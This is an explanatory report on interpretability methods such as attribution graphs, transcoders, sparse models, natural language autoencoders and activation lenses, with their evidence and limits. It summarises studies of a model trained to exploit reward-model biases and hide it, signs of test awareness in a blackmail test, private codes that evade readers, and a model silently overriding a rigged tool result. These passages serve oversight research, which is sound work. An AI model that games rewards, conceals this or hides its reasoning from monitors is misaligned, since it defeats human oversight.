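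Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of connections, so a program prunes it. The program expresses each connection as a share of its target's input, ignoring signs. In the example, the Texas feature's share is 2/6, or a third. If "say Austin" accounts for half of the input to the output, this path has an influence of a sixth. The program adds up the influence of every path from a node to the output and removes the nodes with the least total influence. This usually removes about nine-tenths of the nodes but lowers the explained share of behaviour by only 20%. People then manually group features with similar roles.

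Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which it completed with "Austin". The graph contained two routes to this answer. One was a direct association between Dallas and Austin. In the other, "Dallas" features activated "Texas" features, which combined with "capital" features to activate "say Austin" features.

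The researchers then tested the two-step route by changing the features in the original model:

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Suppress "Dallas" | "Texas" weakens, "say a capital" barely changes, and the model names other state capitals |
| Suppress "capital" | "say a capital" weakens and "Texas" barely changes |
| Suppress "say a capital" | The model no longer names a capital |
| Replace "Texas" with "California", using features from a prompt about Oakland | The model answers "Sacramento" |

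The replacement is the most convincing test, for the same reason that interchange interventions were more informative than ablations. It shows that these features represent the state and that the model uses them to choose the capital. When the researchers replaced Texas with places that weren't US states, they sometimes had to activate the new features more strongly before the answer changed.

Some agreement between the graph and such tests is automatic, because the researchers hold the activations in a range of layers fixed while they make the change, so features within that range must respond as the graph predicts. Lindsey and colleagues therefore put the most weight on changes in the model's answer. The tests were also coarse. They changed whole groups of features at once, and they suppressed a feature by pushing it well below zero rather than just switching it off.

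The results were less consistent for another prompt. When Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, one route estimated the size of the sum and another worked out its last digit. Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, and the answer changed from 95 to 98. This fits the graph if the model added 9 to itself to get the last digit. By the same reasoning, suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 should have produced 92, but the model answered 91.

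### Where tracing fails

Lindsey and colleagues say the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published examples come from that quarter, and even those describe only a small part of what the model does.

Error terms can hide the important steps. When someone disguised a request for malware with odd spelling and capital letters, the model refused it, but nearly all the nodes on the disguised words were error terms. Ameisen and colleagues therefore couldn't trace how the model had recognised the request. Graphs also show only active features, so they leave out features that matter because something has suppressed them.

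The features may be too specific. Ameisen and colleagues found twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completed with "during", but no single feature was active on all twelve. Larger transcoders tended to have narrower features. The labels researchers give to features can also be wrong. From example texts, the researchers thought that one feature represented sums ending in 5, but it detected a 6 and a 9 in the numbers being added. They noticed the mistake because they could check every sum of two numbers below 100, whereas nobody can check a feature for refusing requests on every possible input.

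Frozen attention caused a more basic problem. Given the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the model continued with "Sally". The graph showed that the model had copied the earlier "Sally", but it couldn't show the interesting part, which is why the model had copied from that word and not another.

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, addressed this four months later. A transformer decides how much one token should attend to another by multiplying a list of numbers from the first (the query) with a list from the second (the key). If each list is a sum of features, the score is a sum over pairs of features:

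(q₁ + q₂) · (k₁ + k₂) = q₁·k₁ + q₁·k₂ + q₂·k₁ + q₂·k₂

The researchers can then see which pairs contribute most. In the Sally example, part of the model searched for the name of an aunt or uncle, and "Sally" carried a feature that marked it as one. When the researchers removed that feature from the keys, the model gave common names for aunts instead. In multiple-choice questions, they found features that marked the correct answer. They tested these features by suppressing them on the correct option and adding them to a wrong one.

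This fills the largest gap in the original method. To keep reconstruction errors down, though, Kamath and colleagues used sparse autoencoders instead of transcoders, so effects that pass through an MLP were no longer linear, and a graph may hold only for the exact prompt it came from. The method also doesn't automatically identify what stopped the model from attending to other words.

### The same outputs by different steps

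A transcoder can predict an MLP's outputs perfectly without working in the same way. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, shows this with a network that takes a list of numbers and returns the absolute value of each:

yᵢ = max(0, xᵢ) + max(0, −xᵢ)

A transcoder trained on random inputs learned features that matched these two terms. When Olah made one input, (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …), appear repeatedly in the training data, the transcoder learned an extra feature that detected this whole input and produced the whole output. The original network has no such feature and processes the repeated input like any other.

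The extra feature appears because training rewards sparsity. A faithful transcoder needs three active features for the repeated input, one for each 1. But a single feature such as

max(0, x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2)

has the value 1 on that input, and can set all three outputs to 1 by itself. It gives the right answer with a third as many active features.

A slight change in the input reveals the difference. If x₁ rises to 1.1, only the first output of the original network rises, whereas all three rise if the single feature produces them. Olah therefore tried training the transcoder to match both the original's outputs and how those outputs respond to small changes in each input. This removed the memorised feature. Olah presents the result as preliminary and doubts that an exact match would be desirable in real models, where superposition may blur these responses.

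Cross-layer transcoders have a further way to go wrong. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* describes a network with handwritten weights that takes four inputs and computes

(a XOR b) AND (c XOR d)

The first layer computes the two XORs, and the second checks that both are true. A cross-layer transcoder reproduced every output perfectly without using any features in the second layer. Its eight first-layer features formed a lookup table that wrote the final answer directly into the second layer's output. A graph based on this transcoder would omit the step in which the network combines the two XORs. Separate transcoders for each layer recovered the correct steps.

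The usual sparsity penalty encourages this shortcut. An active feature that writes equally strongly to four layers adds about √4, or 2, to the penalty, while four separate features would add 4. Doing as much as possible with features in the early layers therefore reduces the penalty.

Real language models show signs of the same effect. In GPT-2 small, the first layer of a cross-layer transcoder often had more than three times as many active features as later layers, whereas separate transcoders had similar numbers across layers. The two kinds of transcoder also led to different explanations of how Google's Gemma 2 2B recites the MIT software licence. Separate transcoders suggested that the model combined general features for listing verbs with some memorised text, while the cross-layer transcoder suggested that it had simply memorised the passage.

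Suppressing the general verb features changed the model's next word from "sell" to "selling", and had a similar effect on an invented licence. Nobody knows the correct account of this model, so the cross-layer transcoder could be right about how the model recites the real licence.

This bias would tend to hide the step through Texas, yet that step appeared in the graph, so the bias doesn't obviously undermine the Dallas result. It is a bigger problem when a graph shows no intermediate steps and someone concludes that the model has memorised its answer.

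### Circuits made of neurons

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) at Transluce, an AI research lab, questioned whether transcoders are needed. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, they traced circuits through the original neurons of Llama 3.1 8B. Many earlier comparisons had used the numbers that an MLP adds to the running list, which mix its neurons together. Using the neurons themselves made circuits about 100 times smaller. A better method of estimating each neuron's influence then made them about as small as circuits built from sparse autoencoder features.

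One of their tests was choosing a verb to match its subject, as in "The parents are". The model has about 459,000 neurons. Holding all but about 200 of them at their average values preserved nearly all of its preference for the correct verb, and doing the same to those 200 instead removed nearly all of it. (The count treats the same neuron at two different words as two neurons.)

They also repeated the Dallas experiment. Their method picked out 257 neurons, from which they chose 23 with especially meaningful descriptions. These fell into the same six groups that Lindsey and colleagues had found, including "Texas" and "say a capital". Changing the activity of five of the groups changed the model's answer as expected, but changing the "state" group did not. Across 50 similar questions, adjusting just one neuron made the model name the state instead of its capital in most cases.

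This result supports the two-step account, since a different method found the two steps in a different model. The method also avoids the problem of an unfaithful replacement, because it uses the original model's own neurons and so has no reconstruction errors. The researchers use a simplified version of the model to estimate influence, but they test the resulting circuits in the real one.

But a small circuit isn't necessarily readable. One neuron in the "Dallas" group responds mainly to Houston, and one in the "say Austin" group responds to words ending in "un". The researchers also left out 12 neurons by hand, and they acknowledge a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. Superposition can be common even if each task depends on only a few hundred neurons, because those neurons may do other things in other tasks.

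### Training a model with few connections

Transcoders are used to interpret a network after training has made it hard to read. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, instead changed the training. After every step, they set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. They gradually kept fewer weights until, in the sparsest models, only about 1 in 1,000 was nonzero. A neuron with so few connections can't easily spread a concept across many other units.

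The models learned to predict Python code. The researchers then wrote 20 simple tasks, each with two possible answers, and looked for the smallest circuit that could do each one. They gave every node, such as a neuron or one number in an attention head, an on/off switch, and trained the switches to produce good answers with few active nodes. Nodes that were switched off stayed at their average value. A circuit had to reach a loss of 0.15, or roughly an 86% probability on the correct answer.

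These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models (models without the limit on weights) that predicted code equally well. Removing a circuit's nodes from the full model made it much worse at the task, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

One task was to close a piece of quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections, and works in two steps:

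1. An early MLP layer computes two values at the opening mark. One is positive for any quotation mark. The other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. A later attention head uses the first value to find the opening mark and copies the second value to the end of the text, where it determines which closing mark the model predicts.

A person could write this algorithm down and implement it by hand. But it doesn't account for everything the circuit's main components do. They have 41 connections to the rest of the model, and this task uses only nine.

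In another task, the model had to decide whether a list needed one closing bracket or two. Gao and colleagues found that it identifies opening brackets, averages this signal over all the tokens so far, and predicts two closing brackets if the average is above a threshold. Averaging is not the same as counting, so they expected the model to make particular mistakes. The following figures, with a threshold of 0.15, are made up to show why:

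| Text | Opening brackets | Tokens | Average | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple list | 1 | 10 | 0.10 | One bracket, correct |
| List inside a list | 2 | 10 | 0.20 | Two brackets, correct |
| Long list inside a list | 2 | 20 | 0.10 | One bracket, wrong |
| Simple list after a comment containing a stray bracket | 2 | 12 | 0.17 | Two brackets, wrong |

The full model did make both kinds of mistake. This is strong evidence for the explanation, which predicted failures that the researchers wouldn't have expected from the model's good performance on the original task. Dense models of similar ability also failed on long lists.

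Gao and colleagues chose the three circuits they explained in detail partly because they looked simple, and each took a researcher about a day. The third, which tracks whether a variable holds text or a set, was harder to separate into meaningful parts. They also accept that holding nodes at their average is an imperfect test of faithfulness. *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* reports a replication of their main results, but also evidence that the pruned circuits don't match the model's "true computations". Pruning finds a small set of parts that can do a task, and a network may contain many such sets, as the XOR network did.

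A sparse model has one clear advantage over a transcoder, which is that it can avoid connections between unrelated features. In a transcoder with millions of features, nearly every feature has some connection to every other, including features that are never active together. Ameisen and colleagues found that, for this reason, many of the strongest connections of a "say a game name" feature led to unrelated features. Researchers call these unwanted connections interference weights, and *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity* argues that training with sparse weights is a simple way to ensure there are none. However, sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as dense models of similar ability.

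### Explaining one weight at a time

Circuits explain selected tasks, so they don't show how much of a sparse model is readable overall. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) tested this by sampling non-zero weights from the MLP layers of four models. They set each weight to zero, recorded where the model's predictions changed most, and asked a language model to write a short rule describing those places. For example, setting one weight to zero changed predictions most near words such as "called" and "shouted".

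A good rule should include the places where the weight matters and exclude the others. Suppose removing a weight raises the loss by 100 units. If restoring it only where the rule applies lowers the loss by 80 units, the rule recovers 80% of the effect. If restoring it only where the rule doesn't apply lowers the loss by 10 units, 10% of the effect lies outside the rule. The rule's score is 80%, the lower of 80% and 100% − 10%. The researchers counted a weight as interpretable if its best rule scored at least 75% and applied to no more than half of all tokens.

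| Model | Interpretable on new text | Reliably interpretable across ten samples of new text |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse model of Python code | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse model of simple stories | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Dense model of simple stories | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, a dense model of general text | 5.0% | 0.4% |

For the same comparison, the abstract of *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable* gives 17–35% of non-zero weights in sparse models and 5–9% in dense ones. The stricter test lowers all four figures but widens the relative gap. The two models of simple stories are the fairest comparison because they have the same architecture. Of these, the sparse model does about six times better on the stricter test.

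These rules describe when a weight matters but not what it contributes, so they are less informative than the account of the quotation marks. Even if we count these rules as explanations, most of the non-zero weights in the sparse models remain unexplained. Some may have no short explanation individually and make sense only as part of a larger group.

### Bridges to an existing model

A sparse model trained from scratch is a different model from the dense one that people want to understand. To connect the two, Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with what they call a bridge between them before every attention and MLP layer. Each bridge has an encoder, which converts the dense model's activations into the sparse model's, and a decoder, which converts them back. These are close to interpretive bridges in this report's sense, but they connect two networks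 rather than a network and an explanation in words.

Besides the usual loss for predicting text, the training minimises three quantities:

| Part of the loss | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Translation error | How far the converted activations are from the other model's real ones, in both directions |
| Dense to sparse | How much the predictions differ from the dense model's when the dense model runs up to some layer and the sparse model finishes |
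| Sparse to dense | The same, when the sparse model starts and the dense model finishes |

The last two are included because a small translation error can have large effects. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) gives evidence of this from a related method. When the researchers trained without a similar loss, the reconstructed activations were still very accurate, but replacing some of the model's layers changed its outputs more. Ideally, training would cover every mixture of sparse and dense layers. A model with four attention layers and four MLP layers has 2⁸ = 256 such mixtures, so Gao and colleagues trained only on those that switch once from one model to the other.

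They tested the bridges by changing a feature in the sparse model and carrying the change over to the dense one. The first test used a number in the sparse model that represents the type of quotation mark. If it were 2 for a double mark and −2 for a single one, for instance, they would subtract 4 and use the decoder to convert this into a change in the dense model's activations. The dense model then became much more likely to close the quotation with a single mark, even though the text began with a double one.

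The second test used a number that is strongly negative on lines of code that should end in a colon, such as "while True". Changing it on a line that ended in "return True" made the dense model more likely to add a colon, though the effect was weaker.

The loss trained the mixed models to give the right predictions, so it isn't surprising that they do. The two changes are better evidence, because training didn't directly require them to work. The decoders are also linear, so they can't contain a lookup table like the one in Sutter and colleagues' proof. But the tests show only that the dense model has directions corresponding to two of the sparse model's features, not that it computes or uses those features by the same steps. It might, for example, find the opening quotation mark differently and still respond when someone changes the mark's type.

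### How far the understanding carries over

To test circuit tracing, Ameisen and colleagues compared the influence their graphs predicted one feature would have on another with the effect of removing the first feature from the original model. The rank correlation was 0.72, where 1 would mean that the graphs put the effects in the right order. They also made the same changes to the replacement model and the original and compared the results. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the errors were already substantial. After many layers, the predictions were much worse, and the sizes of the effects could be far off.

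A single link in a graph is therefore more trustworthy than a long chain of them. The claim that Claude 3.5 Haiku uses Texas to get from Dallas to Austin doesn't depend on the whole replacement model being accurate, because the researchers tested it in the original model. The rest of the graph is still a hypothesis. In practice, researchers use a transcoder to choose which experiments to try, out of far more than they could ever run. This is valuable even if some of the links it produces are wrong, as long as researchers check them. A transcoder is less useful for showing that a model does *not* do something, because the missing computation could be in an error term or a skipped step.

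The case for sparse models is weaker, because most of what we know about them comes from tests on the sparse models themselves. The failure on long lists is the best evidence that findings carry over to dense models, since an explanation of a sparse model led researchers to find a mistake that dense models also make. But a dense model could fail for another reason. To show that both models use the same method, researchers would have to find the averaging step in the dense model and change it. Gao and colleagues also found that sparse and dense models tend to find the same tokens hard to predict, but this could be true of almost any two models trained on the same text.

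The researchers don't expect sparse models to match the most capable dense ones. They suggest building a series of sparse models up to roughly the level of GPT-3, in the hope that larger models contain similar circuits. Another proposal is to attach a sparse model to a frontier model for a narrow set of tasks, such as those involving deception. This would take much less work than explaining the whole model, but the bridges between the two models would have to stay accurate on inputs that differ from the training examples. Good results on the training examples wouldn't be enough to show this. In Olah's absolute-value example, the transcoder gave the right output for the repeated input by a method that the network never used.

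## Can a language model put a network's internal states into words?

With transcoders and sparse models, people still have to label features and work through graphs. A language model might do that work and report the result in English. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) introduced a way to train one even though nobody knows the correct descriptions in advance. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) takes the activations that a model computes at one token and describes them in a few short paragraphs.

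### From activation to text and back

An NLA consists of two language models, both made from copies of the target, which is the model under study. It works like this:

1. The target reads a passage, and researchers record its running list of numbers at one token and one layer, usually about two-thirds of the way through the model.
2. The verbaliser receives a fixed prompt that asks for a description of a list of numbers. One token in the prompt is a placeholder, and researchers put the recorded activation in its place. The verbaliser then writes four or five snippets of text.
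3. The reconstructor, which has only the target's layers up to the recorded one, reads this text and nothing else, and produces a new list of numbers.
4. Training adjusts both models to bring the new list closer to the original.

If h is the activation, V(h) is the verbaliser's text and R is the reconstructor, the quantity to minimise is

loss = average of ‖h − R(V(h))‖²

The reconstructor learns by ordinary supervised training, with the recorded activation as the right answer. The verbaliser has no correct description to copy, so it learns by reinforcement. If it writes three descriptions of one activation, and the reconstructions from them have errors of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, training makes descriptions like the first more likely and descriptions like the last less likely.

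Researchers report the result as the share of variance explained, which is 1 minus the loss divided by the activations' average squared distance from their mean. If that average is 0.5 and the loss is 0.15, the score is 1 − 0.15/0.5, or 0.7. The finished NLAs for three Claude models scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

Nothing in the loss requires the text to be readable, or even related to the passage. An untrained verbaliser has never been given an activation in place of a token, and it writes nonsense. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore asked Claude Opus 4.5 to read many passages and imagine what a language model would be "thinking" at the end of each. They trained the verbaliser to produce these summaries from activations, and the reconstructor to produce activations from the summaries, which gave a score of 0.3 to 0.4. During the main training, a penalty kept the verbaliser close to this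 starting style. The descriptions are in plain English because of the summaries and the penalty, not because English gives the best score. In some early runs without the summaries, the text became garbled while the score went up.

### What the descriptions turned up

An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. In one such case, the NLA's descriptions mentioned Russian well before the model replied, and before any obvious cue in the prompt. This led the researchers to suspect a fault in the training data, where they found examples in which the prompt had been translated into English but the response was still in the original language. Anyone with the data could confirm this without trusting the NLA.

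Other findings are harder to confirm. In one safety test, the model had a chance to blackmail an engineer and didn't. It never mentioned being tested, but one description read "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports signs of such awareness on 26% of the problems in a coding test and in less than 1% of ordinary conversations. Rewriting test prompts to be more realistic tended to lower the rate. Pushing the target's activations towards a representation of being tested raised the rate, and pushing them away lowered it.

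Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, accept that some internal state differs between tests and ordinary use. But they point out that a state representing artificial-looking prompts would respond to all these changes in the same way as a belief about being tested. The results are therefore better evidence that the NLA detects a state than that it describes the state correctly.

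Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also ran an auditing game. They used a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that had learned from a fictional research paper of 52 supposed biases in reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. Further training had taught it to exploit 47 of them, for instance by adding chocolate to recipes, and to hide that it was doing so. An AI auditor won if it discovered that the model knew its odd habits exploited reward-model biases. With an NLA but no access to the training data, the auditor won 12–15% of the time. Without an NLA, it won less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools.

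This is a large improvement, though most audits still failed. It also depended on the layer, since descriptions from NLAs trained on later layers mentioned individual biases but not reward models. The researchers had built the NLA from the altered model, so its weights contained some knowledge of the fictional paper. When a description mentioned "reward model biases", the phrase may have come from the activation or from the verbaliser's own weights. A phrase from the weights would still help an auditor, but it would not describe the activation.

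### Are the descriptions true?

Many of the details are false. Given a passage about Korean historical records, for example, the NLA named a specific chronicle that the passage didn't mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used another language model to check such claims against the passages, and ran several other tests:

| Possible problem | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Invented details | Check claims about the passage | Many are false, and the rate stays roughly flat during training. Claims about themes are more reliable than details. |
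| False claims that training fails to discourage | Delete one claim and reconstruct again | Deleting true claims does more harm on average, but the results are too noisy to check a single claim. |
| A private code between the two models | Paraphrase the text, shuffle it or translate it into French | The score falls only slightly. |
| Copying the passage | Look for quotations | Some appear, but the text is too short to hold the long passages used in training. |

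By one count, the passages supported 64% of the Opus 4.6 NLA's claims about themes, 28% of those about named things and 24% of those about finer details. Claims that recur in the descriptions of several neighbouring tokens are more likely to be true, so the researchers advise people to look for repeated themes.

False details can survive training because they still help the reconstructor. The name of the wrong Korean king still indicates that the passage is about Korean history, which is most of what the reconstructor needs. Deleting false claims related to the passage worsened the score more than deleting unrelated ones, as one would expect if the score depended on how close a claim was to the passage's content rather than on whether it was true.

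In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) examined this separately for each claim, using a public NLA for Qwen 2.5, an open language model. The NLA's reconstructions scored 0.84 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Dingeto then changed each specific claim to a contrary one and reconstructed the activation again. This made a noticeable difference for only about 2% of the claims. The true figure is probably higher, because in a similar test, a topic known to be present was detected only 28% of the time. Still, the score stayed high after paraphrasing and collapsed when Dingeto masked the content words, so it seems to depend on the gist of the text.

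The paraphrasing test can miss private codes. For example, the verbaliser might write "mirror" whenever the passage is about a lamp, and the reconstructor might learn to read "mirror" as "lamp". A French translation would still mention a mirror, so the reconstructor might still recover the lamp. Dingeto trained small NLAs on artificial stories whose content was fully known, and codes of this kind appeared in all five standard runs. A separately trained reconstructor exposed them. Between 53% and 89% of the coded wording affected the original reconstructor's output, but only 8–23% affected the new one's, while true claims kept their effect.

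In *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, Denamganaï (2026) made a similar swap with two public NLAs and found signs of a private code in one of them. NLAs may therefore use such codes, but the codes don't explain most of the false claims in large NLAs.

An NLA's text can also be wrong from the start with little effect on its reconstruction score. Denamganaï cites an experiment in which researchers replaced the initial summaries with deliberately false ones. The resulting NLA reconstructed activations almost as well as the normal version (0.68 versus 0.70), but a language model judged only 0.7% of its claims plausible, compared with 7.6% for the normal version. Both usually got the final token of the passage right, which may account for much of their scores. Even the normal version was far less accurate than Anthropic's larger NLA, so the experiment is weak evidence of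 how often a good NLA is right.

### Why the score can't settle what the text means

Denamganaï also proves that no reconstruction score can show what a reader will learn. If an NLA whose descriptions are all correct began swapping "tested" and "not tested" wherever they appear, and its reconstructor swapped them back before starting, every reconstruction would stay the same, and so would every possible score. But a person reading the descriptions would learn the opposite of the truth.

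Real NLAs start from ordinary English, which makes a complete reversal unlikely. Separate checks also provide evidence against one, but the score does not.

Šekrst and Geld make a related point about descriptions that go beyond the passage. They imagine a description that links an activation to apologetic words such as "sorry", then adds that the model has decided to break bad news gently. The first claim may be enough to identify the activation, so the reconstructor may not need the second, which is about what the activation does. If someone replaced the second claim with a false account of the activation's purpose, the score would change only as much as the new words changed the reconstruction.

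The distinction matters because readers can't check claims about purpose against the passage. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measured errors only in claims about the passage, and they warn that their results may not apply to claims about the model's reasoning, which could be more or less accurate.

### Can a reader pick the true account?

Denamganaï tested readers directly on about 95 conversations per model. For each conversation, a language model wrote a short true account and several altered versions with one or two details changed. Another language model, the judge, read an NLA description of one activation and then ranked the accounts. The judge might find some accounts more plausible even without evidence, so Denamganaï also measured how well it did with descriptions from the wrong conversations. If the judge scored 50 out of 100 with those and 56 with the right descriptions, the gain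 would be 6 of a possible 50 points, or 12%.

The gain was 12% for Qwen and about 25% for Gemma, another open model. It was 92–100% when the judge read the conversation itself. But readers of the Qwen descriptions were fairly good at identifying which conversation an account came from, with gains of 58–74%. A description of a passage on Korean history is enough to distinguish the passage from a recipe, but not to tell which king it was about.

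Supporters of NLAs could reply that nobody needs one to find out what a conversation contains, so Denamganaï included a fact that the conversation doesn't settle: whether a hint in the prompt had caused the model's answer to a multiple-choice question. Running the model again without the hint showed whether it had. A simple probe could detect this from the activation, but the NLA's descriptions never mentioned the hint, and judges who read them recovered little of the information.

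Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, also found that the autoencoders' scores on a test of misleading hints stopped improving early in training. They suggest that activations may contain little information about what a model would have done in other circumstances. Denamganaï's probe is evidence against this as a general explanation, though the two studies used different models and hints.

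Their results were more favourable on information that a model contains but doesn't output. They asked Qwen3-8B to judge the age of a blog's author, the period of a book and the native language of an essay's writer. For almost all of the 32 phrasings of the request, it did better when given NLA descriptions of its own activations than when given the passages themselves. This is good evidence that the descriptions convey something from the activations. Claude Opus 4.8, a more capable model, was given only the passages and did much better than Qwen3-8B did with either the passages or the descriptions, so an auditor with a stronger model might not need the NLA for these questions.

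On two of Bazzani and Mossing's tests, including one on the methods behind mathematical answers, performance fell later in training even as reconstruction improved. They also rewarded the verbaliser for claims that a judge could verify. Its claims became substantially more accurate when they did this briefly at the end of training, but when they did it throughout, its descriptions became vague and hedged, because a vague claim is less likely to be false.

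### Asking an activation a question

An NLA determines what its description mentions, but Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, had earlier trained language models to answer specific questions about activations. They add the activations to placeholder tokens in a prompt and follow these with a question such as "Is this sentiment positive?" They train each oracle on about a million examples with known answers. The examples are questions about hidden instructions, yes-or-no classifications, and requests for the tokens just before or after those whose activations were recorded.

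Karvonen and colleagues tested the oracles on 20 models that other researchers had trained to give hints about a secret word without saying it. The oracle had not been trained on activations from these altered models, but it named the secret word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. The best oracles matched or beat every other method on three of four auditing tasks.

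The secret word is a good test because it doesn't appear in the text. In many other tests, the text can give away the answer. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) warns that an oracle might use the activation to work out roughly what the passage said, then answer from the passage. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) found that, on some tasks, a model that saw only the input text did as well as one that saw the activations. A correct answer in those cases doesn't show that anyone has learned about the target's internal states.

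A question can also suggest its own answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained some oracles with a simple recipe and found that small changes in wording changed their scores by about 10%. When they asked why a model had given a certain answer about bypassing electronic locks, one oracle gave a made-up explanation about memorable brand names. An NLA receives no such cue, so a surprising mention of Russian is stronger evidence than a "yes" to "Does the model think the user is Russian?" But an NLA's output may never mention what an investigator cares about. In Denamganaï's test, replacing the NLA with an oracle that received only a general request gave a gain of 19%, still far below the gain from reading the conversation.

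### Reading activations as single words

Another Anthropic paper, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), describes the Jacobian lens, which lists the words that an activation tends to make the model say, now or later. This method doesn't need a second language model to write the description.

To build it, researchers measure how a small change to the activation at one layer would change the final layer's activations, at the same token and at later ones. They average this over many tokens and 1,000 passages to get a matrix, J, for each layer. The lens then gives every token in the vocabulary a score:

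scores = W · norm(J h)

Here W is the matrix the model uses to turn its final activations into predictions, and norm is its usual rescaling step. An older method, the logit lens, leaves out J, which amounts to assuming that every layer represents things the same way the final layer does.

Averaging across passages separates a direction's general effect from effects that depend on the particular passage. Suppose a small push in one direction raises the score for "Texas" by 2, 1 and 3 in three passages. The average is 2, so the lens links that direction with "Texas". If a push in another direction raises the score by 2 in one passage and lowers it by 2 in another, the average is 0, so the lens does not link that direction with "Texas".

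When researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect deeply, it only counted. But in the model's middle layers, the lens showed words such as "halfway" and "done", which were in neither the prompt nor the answer. Interventions suggest that the model uses these representations. When researchers suppressed all of them, it could still write fluently but struggled with complex reasoning.

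The lens applies one fixed formula, so it can't invent an explanation as a verbaliser can, but the reader has to interpret the words it produces. In a model trained to exploit biases in reward models, it produced "reward" and "bias". These words alone don't show whether the model was pursuing a reward, avoiding one or reading about rewards. The basic version of the lens also misses ideas that take more than one token to express.

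An attempt to confirm the Jacobian lens's advantage over the logit lens failed on two versions of GPT-2, with 124 million and 355 million weights. The test measured how highly each lens ranked the model's own next token. The Jacobian lens did worse at all 11 layers tested in the smaller model and at 22 of 23 in the larger one. At the remaining layer it did slightly better, with a rank of 220 against 221. Fitting it on 150 passages instead of 30 made little difference, though the original work used 1,000.

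In the lens's defence, the logit lens it was compared with works unusually well on GPT-2. The lens is also not mainly meant to predict the next token, and a correct reading of "halfway" would count as a failure on that test. But it also did worse at predicting tokens up to five places ahead, which is closer to its purpose. Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on another open model. The GPT-2 result therefore gives reason to doubt that the lens works on every model, especially small ones, but it doesn't overturn the evidence from the interventions on Claude.

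### What is represented and how it is computed

Even an accurate description of an activation would leave out how the network computed it and what the network does with it next. For example, the Clock and Pizza networks both add numbers on a circle, but one adds angles and the other averages positions. A verbaliser might accurately describe an activation in either network as "this is the number 10, as a position on a circle". Researchers had to change a network's internal values and measure its outputs to find out which method it used.

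NLAs, oracles and lenses provide candidate variables for a causal abstraction. An algorithm also needs rules that connect the variables and hold for untested inputs. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that NLAs currently can't reveal the algorithms a model implements.

One NLA case study needed both the NLA's descriptions and an attribution graph. Claude Opus 4.6 had to solve a sum using a tool that the researchers had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The NLA's descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 in advance and was reusing it. The attribution graph showed that, at the final step, the model attended more to its earlier answer than to the tool's result.

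Describing more activations wouldn't remove the need for such evidence, and it would soon become impractical. An NLA writes about 500 tokens for each activation, so covering 1,000 tokens at 60 layers would take about 30 million tokens. The result would be a record of one run, which is closer to Creel's run transparency than to knowing the algorithm.

### Who understands, and how to check

Anyone who reads an NLA's description relies on a second network about as large and as hard to read as the first. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can tell which part of an activation led to which part of the text, and that the verbaliser could infer things the activation doesn't contain. A reader of the Lean proof also relies on a machine, but the checkers are ordinary programs that people wrote, and each accepts a step only if it follows from fixed rules. The NLA's reconstructor is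 another trained network, and it only checks that two lists of numbers are similar.

The verbaliser's fluency is therefore no evidence that anyone understands the target. A person understands it better only if the text helps them do something, such as predict its behaviour or repair it. In the case of the Russian replies, the descriptions helped with repair by leading people to the faulty data. But Bazzani and Mossing cite a study in which NLAs and several other methods were no better than just reading the transcript for predicting whether a change to the prompt would change a model's behaviour.

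A person can test a description without reading the network's weights:

| Check | What it can reveal |
|---|---|
| Compare claims with the passage | How often the NLA invents things, at least about the passage |
| Give the same task to a model that sees only the passage | Whether the activation added anything |
| Use a description of a different activation | Whether readers are relying on the text or on their own guesses |
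| Reconstruct with a separately trained model | Whether the text contains a private code |
| Use a model with a planted secret | Whether the method can find something already known to be there |
| Change the claim, reconstruct, and apply the difference to the target | Whether the claim corresponds to something that affects behaviour |

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues applied the last check to a poem. The NLA's description suggested that Claude was planning to end a line with "rabbit". They changed the rabbit words in the description to mouse words, reconstructed activations from both versions, and added the difference to Claude's activations. The line then ended in a mouse-related rhyme about half the time. In another case, they changed "reward" to "penalty" in descriptions of a prompt that rewarded even numbers, and the model gave more odd numbers.

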